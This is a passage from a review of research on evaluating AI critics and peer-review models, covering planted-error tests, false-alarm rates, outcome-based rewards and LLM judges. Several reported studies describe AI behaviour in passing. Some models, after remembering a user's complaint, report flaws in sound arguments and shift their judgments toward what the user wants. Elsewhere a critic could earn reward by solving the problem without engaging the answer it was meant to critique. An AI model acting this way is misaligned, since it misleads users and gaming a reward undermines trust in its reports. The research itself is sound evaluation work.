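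Checking a number takes more work than quoting it, and models don't always do it unprompted. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 15 astrophysics papers and 15 machine-learning papers. They tested Claude Code, a coding agent that can run programs and download papers, with two prompts. Given a one-sentence request for a referee report, the agent read each astrophysics paper, wrote its review without running any code, and found 29% of the errors. Given long instructions on what to verify, it wrote and ran 21 Python scripts and found 61%.

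Even then, it never downloaded any of the works that the astrophysics papers cited, although it could have. It found 27% of the planted errors about those works' findings. The same researchers' system Skepthical, which must retrieve the cited papers, found 47%. Retrieval gave no clear advantage on the machine-learning papers, where the models seemed to have learned the literature already.

### False alarms

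A detection rate means little without the matching false alarm rate. In an extreme case, *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) gave three open models the full text of published articles and asked whether each contained "clear errors". All three flagged most of the articles. Gemma 3 27B flagged nearly all of them, and GPT-OSS 120B flagged over 90% in six of the eight journals. A check of 30 articles found only two plausible cases of clear errors.

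Experimenters can avoid rewarding such a model by requiring the review to identify the planted flaw, but this requirement still favours reviewers who raise many objections. Teo and colleagues' system found more contradictions with every additional review, up to six, the most they tried. Pooling all of Litvak's systems raised the number of errors found from 71 to 93. Litvak didn't measure false alarms, so nobody knows how many mistaken criticisms an author would have to read to find the 22 extra errors.

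Zubeldia and colleagues measured both. They had each system review the original papers too, and a panel of language models, computer algebra and short programs checked the errors that it claimed to find there. These are some of the results for astrophysics:

| Reviewer | Planted errors found | Claimed errors in the originals that were clearly false |
|---|---|---|
| Skepthical | 70.6% | 2.8% |
| GPT-5.5, long instructions | 61.3% | 3.4% |
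| GPT-5.5, one-sentence prompt | 60.5% | 8.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, long instructions | 53.3% | 5.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, one-sentence prompt | 36.7% | 1.0% |

Opus 4.7 with the short prompt did best in the table on false alarms, but it missed nearly two thirds of the errors. For GPT-5.5, the long instructions hardly changed the detection rate but cut the share of false claims by more than half. The detection rates depend largely on judgments by other language models, and a person checked them for only one paper.

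The right-hand column is a share of the reviewer's claims, so it can mislead when the number of claims changes. On the machine-learning papers, the long instructions reduced GPT-5.5's false claims from 12 to 9, but the share rose from 9% to 13% because its total claims fell from 131 to 69. An author would probably prefer fewer false claims, though a busy editor might care more about the share.

How often a criticism was false depended more on the type of claim than on the reviewer. Among the leading systems, 30% of the claimed mathematical errors in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning were clearly false, compared with 3% of general criticisms. Mathematical claims are easier to refute, so the gap may not mean that the general criticisms were better. The researchers had also removed any point that was open to interpretation before they checked the rest, so the request for "more robust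 analysis" of the reading-app report would never have counted as a false alarm.

The original papers may also have serious problems, even though they were published, so someone has to check each claimed error before counting it as a false alarm. This applies even to the "clear errors" that the three open models claimed to find in most articles.

It is easier to be confident that a text has no flaws when it is short. *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) gave five Claude models 40 sound arguments to evaluate. Without any memory of earlier conversations, no model falsely reported flaws in more than 4% of the arguments. In another condition, each model first talked to a user who described a setback, such as a failed exam, caused by feedback that had let errors through. The user was frustrated at having been reassured instead of corrected. The model could write a note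 about this user, and the experimenters loaded the note into a new session with the arguments.

With these notes, four of the five models asserted flaws in 46% to 65% of the sound arguments, including Opus 4.7, which rose from about 1% to 60%. All five models also gave lower grades to fully correct mathematical proofs. The study shows that a remembered complaint about soft feedback can be enough to make a model criticize sound arguments. It doesn't measure the effect of a direct request for harsh criticism, because nobody made one in the new session.

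Catching more flawed arguments could hardly make up for so many false alarms. Without notes, Claude Fable 5 caught 81% of the flawed arguments in a related test. If half of all arguments are flawed, at least 81/(81 + 4), or 95%, of the arguments it criticizes are flawed. With the notes, it criticized 54% of the sound arguments. Even if it caught every flawed one, only 100/(100 + 54), or 65%, of its criticisms would be of flawed arguments. A reader who asks for a tougher critic might mistake the extra objections for better criticism.

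Notes about users who wanted kindness had the opposite effect. Fable 5 then missed 24% of the flawed arguments, and Sonnet 4.6 missed 26% instead of 21%. Testing only flawed arguments would reveal this problem but not the much larger one with sound arguments.

### Planted flaws and natural flaws

Experimenters tend to plant errors that are easy to insert and check, such as altered numbers and reversed claims. Many serious flaws in real research are omissions, such as a missing control group. Litvak planted some omissions by deleting information, and all seven errors that no system found were omissions. The extra half hour of reading in the app classes would be an even harder case, because the district never mentioned it, so there would be nothing to delete.

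A planted error also tends to contradict the rest of the text. If an experimenter changes the district's gain from 6 points to 9 in one sentence, the tables still show 6, and a reviewer can catch the error by comparing the two. A district that had miscalculated the gain would probably report the same wrong number everywhere. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) describes planted errors that are contradictions by design. One reverses a statement that a study trained and tested on separate data, but leaves the description of the separate data unchanged elsewhere in the paper. Finding it requires careful reading but not much judgment about research.

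An experimenter can remove the contradiction by making the same change throughout the text, but may then remove the flaw as well. If the report gives a gain of 2 points in every sentence and table, it simply describes a less effective app. The flaw remains only if the conclusion needs a larger gain than that, which is a matter of judgment. This may be why annotators found some of Dycke and Gurevych's edits hard to classify. (Researchers who insert bugs into code to train critics have less trouble here, because they can run the program.)

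The wording can also reveal a planted flaw. Human raters examined 50 of Teo and colleagues' contradictions and found that 34% didn't fit well with the surrounding sentences, although only 8% sounded obviously AI-written. Some are also statements that no author would make. In the paper on defending CLIP, one edit has the authors admit that their approach offers nothing new.

For these reasons, natural flaws may be harder to find. Dycke and Gurevych argue that a system that doesn't respond to planted flaws will also fail on real papers, but that success with planted flaws guarantees little about how it will do on real ones. The second claim seems right, but the first is less certain because real mistakes can come with other signs of carelessness that a reviewer might notice.

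Teo and colleagues also tested their systems on real mistakes, using 211 papers that authors had withdrawn from a preprint server with a comment explaining what was wrong. Their own system raised the problem described in the comment in 16% of cases and a similar one in 26%, whereas it found 41% of the planted contradictions when it wrote four reviews. They report that every system did worse on the real mistakes, but by their own figures AI Reviewer did better. It found 6.5% of the planted contradictions, and in the withdrawn papers it raised the problem described in the comment in 9% of cases and a similar one in 14%.

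The comparison is difficult in any case, because most of the withdrawn papers were about theoretical mathematics and physics, whereas the planted contradictions were in AI papers. The authors' comments were also sometimes too vague to match with confidence. One comment mentions only a flaw in Lemma 9. A review of that paper said that the correctness of Lemmas 7 and 9 was "not convincingly established", especially an intricate algorithm in Lemma 9. This counted as a miss under the strict version of the test.

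## Critique models judged by whether errors get found or fixed

An outcome test measures whether a critique helps someone else, not just whether the critic noticed a planted flaw. A critique passes if people find more errors with it than without it, if a judge reaches more accurate verdicts, or if a reviser produces a better text. Suppose 30 of 100 readers find the main flaw in the school district's report on their own, and 50 of another 100 find it after reading a critique. The critique raised the share who found the flaw by 20 percentage points, and measuring this didn't require anyone to rate the critique's centrality or strength.

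The group without a critique is essential because readers and revisers often do well on their own. The result also depends on who reads the critique, since a careless reader can ignore a good one.

### Early experiments with summaries and code

The first large outcome tests used OpenAI models that are long out of date, but later researchers still use the test designs. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, asked people to find faults in summaries of stories and articles. Some worked alone, and others could see up to eight model-written critiques. Those who saw critiques reported about 50% more faults, mostly by adopting the model's points.

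To test whether people had accepted bad suggestions, the researchers had some writers produce misleading summaries, each with a flaw that was hard to detect, and later asked those writers whether readers had found it. Readers found the intended flaw 45% of the time with critiques and 27% without. The writers considered 71% of the assisted readers' criticisms valid, compared with 73% of the unassisted readers', so the additional criticisms were not noticeably worse.

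Saunders and colleagues also tested whether a model can state every flaw it can detect. The model chose between two summaries either by estimating whether each was flawed or by writing a critique of each and having a person judge how serious the critiques were. The model's own estimates led to better choices, and larger models did not close the gap. The model may have detected flaws it couldn't put into words, but it may also have relied on other clues, such as a writing style it associated with careless work. On two simpler tasks, addition and reading comprehension, choosing by critique worked better.

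In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and describe each bug as if they had caught it in a review. Raters then judged whether a critique included the described bug, missed anything severe, raised a nitpick or invented a problem. The researchers used these judgments to train CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that writes critiques.

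CriticGPT caught more of the inserted bugs than paid reviewers did, but it also raised more nitpicks and invented more problems. Critiques with more claims were more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include a false one. The researchers could adjust this balance by generating many critiques, scoring each on its predicted quality plus a bonus for each passage it criticized, and choosing the one with the highest score. A larger bonus led to more complete critiques with more spurious claims. The researchers didn't know which balance would be best for training other models. When programmers edited CriticGPT's critiques, the results were about as complete as CriticGPT's own and had fewer invented problems.

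In another test, an early critic made no significant difference when programmers had to pick the right one of two solutions to a hard contest problem. They saw a critique of each solution and had 20 minutes to choose, without running any code. The researchers had needed many attempts from ChatGPT to get a correct solution to such problems. The critics couldn't spot the wrong solutions' bugs, which were ChatGPT's own mistakes rather than inserted ones.

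McAleese and colleagues also tried CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers that one person had rated flawless. When CriticGPT criticized an answer and a second person saw the critique, that person rated the answer substantially lower in 24% of cases. Second raters who saw no critiques did so in 6% of cases. The difference probably overstates the effect of reading a critique, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT criticized, and these may have been worse to begin with. A better control would be to show the same answers to other raters without the critiques.

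### Correct verdicts for the wrong reasons

Many outcome tests record only whether a judge accepts or rejects an answer. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *FindTheFlaws*, measured how often a model that rejects a flawed answer also knows what is wrong with it. In one of their five datasets, each of 191 science questions comes with a correct solution and a flawed one. Experts, most of them with PhDs, had reviewed both and tried to make the errors subtle enough to fool a non-expert. The models judged each solution and described any error, and another model compared the description with the experts' own:

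| Model | Flawed solutions rejected | Flawed solutions with the right error named | Correct solutions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 92% | 65% | 42% |
| o3-mini | 96% | 62% | 45% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 96% | 53% | 62% |
| GPT-4o | 75% | 41% | 34% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 68% | 31% | 46% |

These models are old, but the gap between the first two columns would matter for any model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rejected as many flawed solutions as o3-mini, but it named the right error less often and rejected most of the correct solutions. Some of the gap comes from disagreement about which step contains the first error. Even a model that saw the correct and flawed solutions side by side, and was told which was which, agreed with the experts on only 74% of the errors, so o3-mini's 62% is closer to the practical maximum than it looks.

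Recchia and colleagues also had GPT-4 write arguments about whether a program worked, sometimes with a prompt that implied the verdict. Programmers found problems in 323 of the 648 arguments that reached the right verdict. When an argument reached the wrong verdict, o3-mini identified the problem a programmer had described in 60% of cases, compared with only 24% when the verdict was right but the reasoning was faulty. A second programmer did about as well, with 60% and 26%. The drop may be partly because a faulty argument can be described in several ways, but it also suggests that readers who agree with a critic's verdict are unlikely to notice that the critique itself is wrong.

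### Giving a weaker judge a critic

*When does debate help a weak judge?*, by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, tested whether critiques improve a weaker model's verdicts. A stronger model answered a programming problem or a logic puzzle, and the weaker model judged the answer. A program could check whether the answer was correct. In the "consultancy" condition, the judge read only the stronger model's defence of its answer. In the debate condition, another copy of the stronger model first decided whether it agreed with the answer, then argued for its view.

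The researchers scored the judges by macro-F1, which averages the F1 for "correct" verdicts and the F1 for "incorrect" ones, so a judge who accepts everything scores badly. They also reviewed transcripts with correct verdicts to see how often the judge had done its own checking:

| Stronger model | Judge | Change in macro-F1 with debate (points) | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
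|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Most of the benefit came from the critic's first message. In the three pairings where debate helped, removing the later rebuttals did not significantly change the score, and the judge gave the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases. The experiment is therefore mainly evidence about single critiques.

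In one successful case, the task was to build a tree with *n* nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given number *s*. The proposed program ruled out only values of *s* below *n*. The critic pointed out that the smallest possible sum is 2*n* − 1, which is 5 for a tree with 3 nodes, so a sum of 3 is impossible. The judge worked out the minimum for itself, tried the example and rejected the program. Without the critic, the judge had traced the program on the sample inputs, found nothing wrong and accepted it.

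In another case, the critic correctly objected that a program failed when *n* = 0. The judge wrote a table of checks that included a special rule for *n* = 0 that wasn't in the program, then confidently rejected the objection. This critique engaged the program just as well as the critique about the tree did, but it gets no credit under an outcome test.

Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped when the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. A judge could gain from such a critic by copying its verdict without considering its reasons. The high rates of checking in the successful pairings make this less likely, but a condition in which the judge sees only the critic's verdict would test it more directly. The explanation is also tentative because there were only five pairings.

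The size of the gain also depended on the comparison condition. Debate's advantage for the larger Qwen pair shrank when the judge was given a simpler prompt, partly because the original prompt had made the judge perform unusually badly in the consultancy condition.

In some pilot debates on mathematics problems, models often reached the right final answer through steps that made no sense. A critique that exposes such a step is right about the reasoning, but it pushes the judge towards the wrong verdict if the judge has to rule only on the final answer.

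### Asking people to settle only the dispute

People who can't check a long proof may still be able to check one alleged error in it. Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Human Comprehension*, built a mathematics benchmark on this idea, in which an answer counts as correct unless a critic establishes a specific error. It works as follows:

1. A model writes a question and its own answer. The question is dropped if the model due to answer it shows that the question is ill-posed or the author's answer is wrong.
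2. The other model answers the question.
3. The author accepts this answer or criticizes it, with evidence that a judge can check in a short excerpt, such as a counterexample or a mistake in algebra.
4. The two models can debate the criticism, and a panel of other models rules on it. If the panel is not unanimous, people decide.

Eight models wrote questions in 44 areas of mathematics, which gave 2,464 pairs of a question and an answering model. The models that wrote the questions disputed about 620 answers. The panels upheld 566 of these criticisms and rejected 10, which left only 44 for people to decide.

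The judges had to consider the critic's reason as well as the answer. If an answer contains a mistake but the critic names a different one, such as calling a proof circular when it omits a case, the verdict is "wrong problem" and the critic loses. The critic also loses if the complaint is accurate but minor. A critique that mixes a real error with false claims still wins, which is close to scoring it by its best point.

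The "wrong problem" rule is a good way to judge critiques, but in a benchmark that also ranks the answering models, it counts a wrong answer as a success if the critic misdiagnoses the error.

The unanimity rule protects against a single bad judge, but not against a mistake that all the judges make. In one case, the answering model confused two ways of measuring the size of a mathematical operator and admitted this in the debate. The stronger judges upheld the criticism, but GPT-3.5 ruled it incorrect even though it acknowledged the admission.

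Marro and colleagues restrict the method to subjects where errors leave evidence that someone can check locally. The table showing principals moving classes would qualify, but the objection that 6 points are not worth the price would not, because no excerpt of the report can settle it.

### Training critics on the revisions they produce

An outcome test can also supply the reward for training a critic. Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, had a critic write four critiques of each answer, and had the model that wrote the answer produce five revisions for each critique. Another model compared every revision with the original. The critique's reward, called critique utility, is

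CU = (revisions judged better + 0.5 × ties) / all revisions

If three of the five revisions are better, one is about the same and one is worse, the reward is 3.5/5, or 0.7. The judge never sees the critique, so a critique can't raise the reward just by sounding impressive.

For comparison, the researchers trained another critic on a model's preferences between critiques. These are results for critics based on Llama 3 8B. The middle column is the average critique utility as a percentage, with GPT-4 as the judge, and the last column is the accuracy of the revised answers on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems:

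| What the reviser read | Revisions preferred | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No critique | 72.6% | 54.4% |
| Critique by the untrained critic | 75.8% | 58.1% |
| Critique by the critic trained on preferred critiques | 72.9% | 60.8% |
| Critique by the critic trained on better revisions | 84.3% | 71.0% |

The original answers were 42.1% accurate on GSM8K, so revising without any critique accounts for 12 of the 29 points gained with the best critic. On the broader preference measure, three of the five untrained critics produced worse results than no critique.

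Human raters then compared critiques and revisions for 200 answers. They preferred the revision-trained critic's critiques to the preference-trained critic's by only 8.5 percentage points (wins minus losses), but to those of the much larger Llama 3 70B by 50.5 points. Revisions based on the revision-trained critic's critiques won by about 20 points in both comparisons. Raters' preferences between critiques were therefore a poor guide to which critiques led to better answers. The preference-trained critic tended to write thorough analyses with vague suggestions, and it sometimes misidentified what it was criticizing.

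A critic can earn a reward for better revisions without engaging the original answer. If it solved the mathematics problem and wrote out the solution, it would earn a high reward even if it said nothing about where the first attempt went wrong. Yu and colleagues also found that larger revisers made better use of critiques, so the same critique can earn different rewards depending on the reviser.

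Researchers have since tried to reward both the critique and its effect. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) compares three rewards. The first averages ratings of the critique alone on six criteria, including whether it is specific, faithful and important. A critic who corrects the district's figure label could do well on this measure, because importance is only one of the six. The second reward depends only on whether the revision is better. For the third, a model sees the original, the critique and the revision, and judges whether the critique identifies a real weakness, the reviser acts on it, and that aspect of the text improves. This is the closest of the three to measuring engagement, but it relies on the model's judgment of all three points, and a good critique still loses credit if the reviser ignores it.

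*Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) describes a simpler filter for choosing training data. A weak model criticizes a stronger model's answer, and the researchers keep the critique only if the revised answer is correct and the critique passes a separate check for relevance and usefulness. They added the second check because a correct revision can follow a vague or irrelevant critique. The filter can still keep a critique that made no difference, because it does not require the original answer to be wrong.

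The link between critique and repair is much clearer in an example from *Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page*, an October 2026 study on generating websites. A critic found that a poll-voting page revealed the results too early and that a missing identifier stopped votes from registering. The reviser fixed both problems, and the two corresponding tests went from failing to passing. The study also found that longer critiques by its trained critic preceded better pages, with average scores rising from 38.5 for the shortest critiques to 54.0 for the longest. The researchers don't treat this as causal, because they didn't control the length of the critiques.

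### Controls for help that has nothing to do with the critique's content

Suppose an experimenter asks four groups of 100 editors to revise the reading-app report, and counts how many redo the comparison using the classes as the lottery originally drew them. The results might be:

| What the editors read first | Editors who fixed the comparison |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 |
| A critique of a different report | 12 |
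| "Please check the methods again" | 25 |
| The broken-lottery critique | 70 |

Sixty more editors fixed the problem with the broken-lottery critique than with no critique, but 15 of those might have fixed it after any request to check the methods. The other 45 are better evidence that the critique's content helped. The critique of a different report tests whether editors simply work harder after reading something that looks like a review, so it should be similar in length and tone to the real one.

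Revisions made without a critique should also get equal effort in the comparison. Saunders and colleagues found that critiques improved a model's revisions only if the model first wrote several critiques and picked the one it considered most helpful. But when it wrote eight revisions without any critique and picked the best, the results were about as good and possibly better. Some of the apparent benefit of critiques can therefore come from having more attempts.

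A reviser that gets a second try can also succeed by luck. If a model answers a question correctly 20% of the time, it will do so after a useless critique one time in five. *Critique-GRPO* (2025) reduces this problem, but may not remove it, by testing critiques on questions that the model persistently failed. A model with a 20% chance of success would still fail four attempts in a row 41% of the time.

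Researchers can also give the reviser people's verdicts without their reasons. *Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement* (2026) reports a test on 50 queries, in which a language model revised answers using either experts' written critiques or only votes. Both kinds of revision scored higher than the originals, and the difference between them was not statistically significant. The critique-based revisions had the highest average score on 22 queries, the vote-based ones on 10 and the originals on 18. In one case, the vote-based method cut a rambling answer from 1,643 words to 478, while the critique-based version kept much of the irrelevant material. The critiques may have helped on some queries, but most of the average improvement seems possible without them.

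None of these comparisons shows that a particular critique named the right problem. To show that, someone has to compare the critique with a known error, as McAleese and colleagues did with inserted bugs and Recchia and colleagues did with expert annotations. When nobody knows the error in advance, a judge can check the error the critic alleges, as in the benchmark by Marro and colleagues. With either check, a good critique can also get credit when its readers ignore it. In the *n* = 0 case, running the program once would have shown that the critic was right.

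## Language models as judges of critiques

Comparing a critique with a known error, or checking an error it alleges, takes time. Cooper and colleagues' raters needed about 10 minutes for each short critique, and at that rate 3,000 critiques would take 500 hours. Many researchers therefore give at least part of the work to an LLM judge, a large language model that scores or compares texts. The failures of engagement a judge can catch depend on what it reads and what it has to decide.

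### Four ways to set up a judge

The simplest judge reads the text and the critique and gives one overall score, or reads two critiques and picks the better one. The score can in principle reflect everything that matters, but a 0.3 doesn't show whether the critic attacked a straw man or argued badly against the right claim. Comparing two critiques adds other problems. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) summarizes evidence that judges are sensitive to the order of the candidates and can recognize and prefer their own writing. Experimenters can address the order effect by asking again with the critiques swapped. Judges also apply different standards to different pairs of answers, but *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that writing out explicit criteria first substantially reduces this.

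With a rubric, the judge gives several scores, such as LMCA's scores for centrality and strength, but it can score only the qualities that the rubric names. *PRISM* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for human and AI peer reviews, uses a rubric with five dimensions, each scored from 0 to 2: whether the author can act on a comment, whether it names a specific part of the paper, whether it gives reasons, whether it proposes a solution, and whether its tone is professional. The reviewer who corrected the school district's figure label would get about 8 points out of 10 for naming the chart and saying what to change. The broken-lottery reviewer would get about 5, losing points mainly for not suggesting a remedy. The judge doesn't see the paper when it scores these comments, so a reviewer who had made up the table in the appendix would get just as many points for specificity.

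Another kind of judge compares a critique with reference critiques and decides whether they raise the same issue. A match suggests that the critic found an issue that an expert also thought worth raising. But the critic gets no credit for a flaw that the experts missed, and can match a reference while adding a false detail. Measuring similarity without a judge is much worse. Phan and colleagues cite a test in which BERTScore, a common measure of similarity in meaning, fell by only about 2 points when researchers compared reviews with references written for a different paper. *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German law exams, has judges compare each essay with a model solution but give credit for legally sound deviations. This is fairer to original answers, but the judge then has to decide what is sound without help from the reference.

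A judge can also split a critique into small statements and check them one by one. *The Critique of Critique* (2024) describes an early system of this kind, MetaCritique, which works in three steps:

1. GPT-4 writes a reference critique of the answer under review.
2. It splits the critiques into "atomic information units", the smallest statements that make sense on their own.
3. It checks the statements. Precision is the share of the critique's statements that are correct, and recall is the share of the reference's statements that the critique covers.

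This design is good at catching a false detail in an otherwise sound critique, but it loses the connections between statements. The figure-label critique would have perfect precision. The bad reason against the lottery contains two true statements (chance decided the classes, and teachers know their pupils) and one false one (this undermines the result), so its precision is 2/3. The reviewer could raise that to 9/10 by adding seven true remarks about the report.

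### A pool of flaws from all reviewers

Phan and colleagues check individual statements too, but their reference comes from everyone who reviewed the paper. They took 600 papers submitted to three machine-learning conferences, with the human reviews and new reviews by five automated systems. The main judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small Google model from 2025. For each paper, it does the following:

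1. It lists the flaws that any of the reviews alleges and merges those that describe the same problem.
2. It reads the paper and labels each flaw valid or invalid, without knowing how many reviewers raised it.
3. It labels a valid flaw critical if fixing it would take new experiments, a revised proof or a change to a core claim, and minor if editing the text would be enough.

The researchers measured each reviewer's recall against the valid flaws in this pool, then repeated the analysis on 150 papers with two other judges. These are the results for critical flaws:

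| Reviewer | Gemini, 600 papers | Gemini, 150 papers | Claude Haiku 5.5, 150 papers | GPT-5.6-Sol, 150 papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer2 | 0.644 | 0.613 | 0.425 | 0.448 |
| DeepReview | 0.349 | 0.332 | 0.260 | 0.281 |
| Human reviewers | 0.311 | 0.308 | 0.374 | 0.316 |
| TreeReview | 0.245 | 0.304 | 0.144 | 0.127 |
| CycleReviewer | 0.223 | 0.228 | 0.159 | 0.177 |
| SEA | 0.197 | 0.237 | 0.185 | 0.197 |

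Reviewer2 leads under every judge, but on the 150 papers its lead over human reviewers is 30 percentage points with Gemini, 13 with GPT-5.6-Sol and 5 with Haiku. The claim that it finds more critical flaws than a typical human reviewer is therefore much better supported than the claim that it finds twice as many.

A pool gives reviewers credit for valid flaws that no human noticed, but it makes recall depend on who else contributed. If a human reviewer found 4 of the 10 flaws in a pool and a new system adds 10 of its own, the human's recall drops from 0.4 to 0.2 although the review hasn't changed. This favours systems that raise many points. A "critical" flaw also isn't necessarily central, because a flaw in a side claim can require a new experiment.

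The judge labelled about 3.6% of Reviewer2's alleged flaws invalid, and 16.2% of CycleReviewer's. Reviewer2 criticized one paper for not adequately explaining how much computation its method needs, although the paper reported training times for the method and a standard alternative. The researchers consider both rates lower bounds because the judge rarely rejects a flaw, especially a generic one. It accepted 94% of the flaws that only one reviewer had raised. GPT-5.4 found 45% of criticisms unsound or uncertain when applying Ryu and colleagues' stricter rule about false premises. The papers and reviewers were different, but the measured rate of invented flaws depends a lot on the judge and its instructions.

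Twenty experienced researchers checked the judge's labels on 30 papers. On validity, they agreed with the judge 76.8% of the time, and F1 was 0.875. F1 can be that high at this level of agreement only if nearly all the agreement was about valid flaws, so the test provides little evidence that the judge can recognize an invalid one. On severity, the weighted kappa was only 0.35. The paper reports that the severity labels were always within one step of each other, but they have to be, because the scale has only two levels. Judges can do far better on more concrete questions. In *SecRespond* (2026), a security expert and three LLM judges graded checkpoints in an AI agent's response to a cyberattack, and their kappa was 0.94.

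### Why the order of the flaws told so little

Phan and colleagues also measured whether reviewers put critical flaws first. Each valid flaw has a weight *w*, which is 2 if it is critical and 1 if it is minor, and a position *p* in the review. The score is

sum of w / log₂(p + 1)

divided by the same sum for the best possible order. Suppose a review lists two minor flaws and then two critical ones, the worst order for those four. The sum is 1 + 0.63 + 1 + 0.86 = 3.49, the best order would give 4.19, and the score is still 0.83. A review with flaws of only one kind automatically gets 1. It is therefore no surprise that all the averages on the 600 papers were between 0.967 and 0.984.

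A review with no valid flaws gets 0, so the average depends more on which flaws the judge accepts than on their order. CycleReviewer tied for first among the automated systems (0.977) when Gemini was the judge, but came last (0.783) when GPT-5.6-Sol was. The researchers sensibly draw no conclusions from this ranking. One could instead measure prioritization by checking whether a review's first point describes the most damaging flaw.

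### Detecting deficient reviews with tools

A careless human review often looks careless, but Duan and Li (2026) argue in *TADDLE* that a model that has misread a paper writes a long, well-organized review with made-up specifics. For example, the review might object that a method doesn't extend to multi-class classification when the appendix has a section on that. A judge has to compare the review with the paper to catch such errors.

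The system uses a language model to select which of four tools to apply to a review. One tool checks the review's claims against the paper and, if necessary, other literature. The other three classify errors, check whether each criticism gives the author a direction for revision, and flag bias or hostility. A smaller model, fine-tuned on expert labels, then uses the tools' findings to classify whether the review is deficient and in which of six ways.

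Duan and Li had four models write 1,800 reviews of 50 papers. The prompts told the models to act as competent reviewers or as reviewers with a particular defect, such as misreading trends in figures. Eighteen experts labelled the reviews by their content. On 90 test reviews, 28 of them deficient, the system classified 90% correctly as deficient or not and identified 75% of the deficient ones, for an F1 of 0.82. Longformer, an older text classifier, had an F1 of 0.66, but with so few reviews the difference was not statistically significant. The system was much worse at identifying the type of defect, with an average F1 of 0.43.

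Removing the tool for bias and hostility reduced F1 by 0.14, while removing the one that checks claims against the paper reduced it by 0.08. This suggests that the system relies heavily on tone, which has little to do with engagement. But some of these differences may be noise, because turning off the literature search reduced correct verdicts by about eight, even though the full system searched only about once in 20 reviews, or four or five times in the whole test set.

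The reviews were also written to order, so their defects may be more obvious than those in real reviews. None of the six types covers a correct criticism of something unimportant, so the system can help an editor find reviews based on a misreading of the paper, but not reviews that are accurate about minor points and overlook the important ones.

### Consistency and shared blind spots

*Counterargument for Critical Thinking as Judged by AI and Humans*, a small study from Luleå University of Technology, compared ratings of counterarguments that 36 master's students wrote in response to AI-generated arguments. The raters were other students, an expert and several models. Agreement with the expert, corrected for chance, was 0.33 for all but one of the models and 0.17 for LLaMA 4 Maverick, lower than the values for students. The expert was stricter about logic than the models or the average student.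 The paper concludes that models can assess counterarguments fairly similarly to experts, but 0.33 seems too low to justify replacing the expert, particularly when logic matters most.

Human ratings aren't a reliable standard either. For *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), two experts compared 180 pairs of legal arguments and agreed on 100, barely more than the 90 expected from coin flips. In *BriefMe* (2025), experts rated the fairness of scores given to summaries of legal arguments. An LLM judge's scores received an average fairness rating of 4.6 out of 5, while human assessors' scores received averages between 2.4 and 4.2.

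Models often agree with each other more than people do, but this doesn't make them right. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites two small judges whose scores were highly repeatable but only weakly correlated with human ratings. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three examiners graded Thai bar exams, and one scored certain contested answers differently from the other two. Of 26 models, 22 tended to score these answers more like the two who agreed, and none consistently scored like the third examiner. If the third examiner had a good point, adding more models would only have made it look more unusual.

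Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, make a similar argument about models that review papers. They had GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 review 60 conference submissions. The models' scores correlated at 0.49 with each other and 0.15 with human scores. Human reviewers' scores correlated with each other at about 0.14, so a model agreed with a human about as well as a second human would. But averaging several human reviews partly cancels their errors, which go in different directions, while models trained on similar data probably share many errors.

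If the errors of any two judges have correlation *r*, averaging *n* equally good judges leaves this share of one judge's error variance:

r + (1 − r)/n

With independent errors, ten judges reduce the variance to 10%. With a correlation of 0.5, they reduce it only to 55%, and no number of judges can get it below 50%. Judges from different developers help only if their errors are less alike. (The 0.49 is a correlation between scores, not errors, and two judges can also agree because both are right.)

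A judge could be particularly bad at noticing generic criticism if it tends to write the same stock questions as the critic. Baumann and colleagues found the phrase "how does the method handle" in Claude's reviews of 21.7% of the papers, whereas the most common phrases in human reviews appeared for fewer than 1%. Detecting this repetition requires comparing a critic's reviews of different papers, which a judge that reads one review at a time can't do.

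### Style, length and training against the judge

*LitReview Arena* (2026) gives an extreme example of a judge model's preferences in writing. Experts compared literature reviews by people and by AI systems and ranked the human ones first. A Qwen model judging overall usefulness gave the human reviews an Elo rating (a score based on wins in paired comparisons) of 310 and GPT-5.2's reviews 2,490. It agreed moderately well with the experts about which literature a review covered, but poorly about whether the review's claims had support. A judge of critiques with these tendencies would detect that a reviewer mentioned the lottery, but might miss that the reviewer's reason was bad.

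An LLM judge's scores can correlate strongly with human scores and still be distorted. In *EuroExec* (2026), the judge's scores correlated strongly with those of human evaluators, but they were too high for the best models and too low for the worst. The same bias in a judge of critiques would exaggerate how much better one critic is than another.

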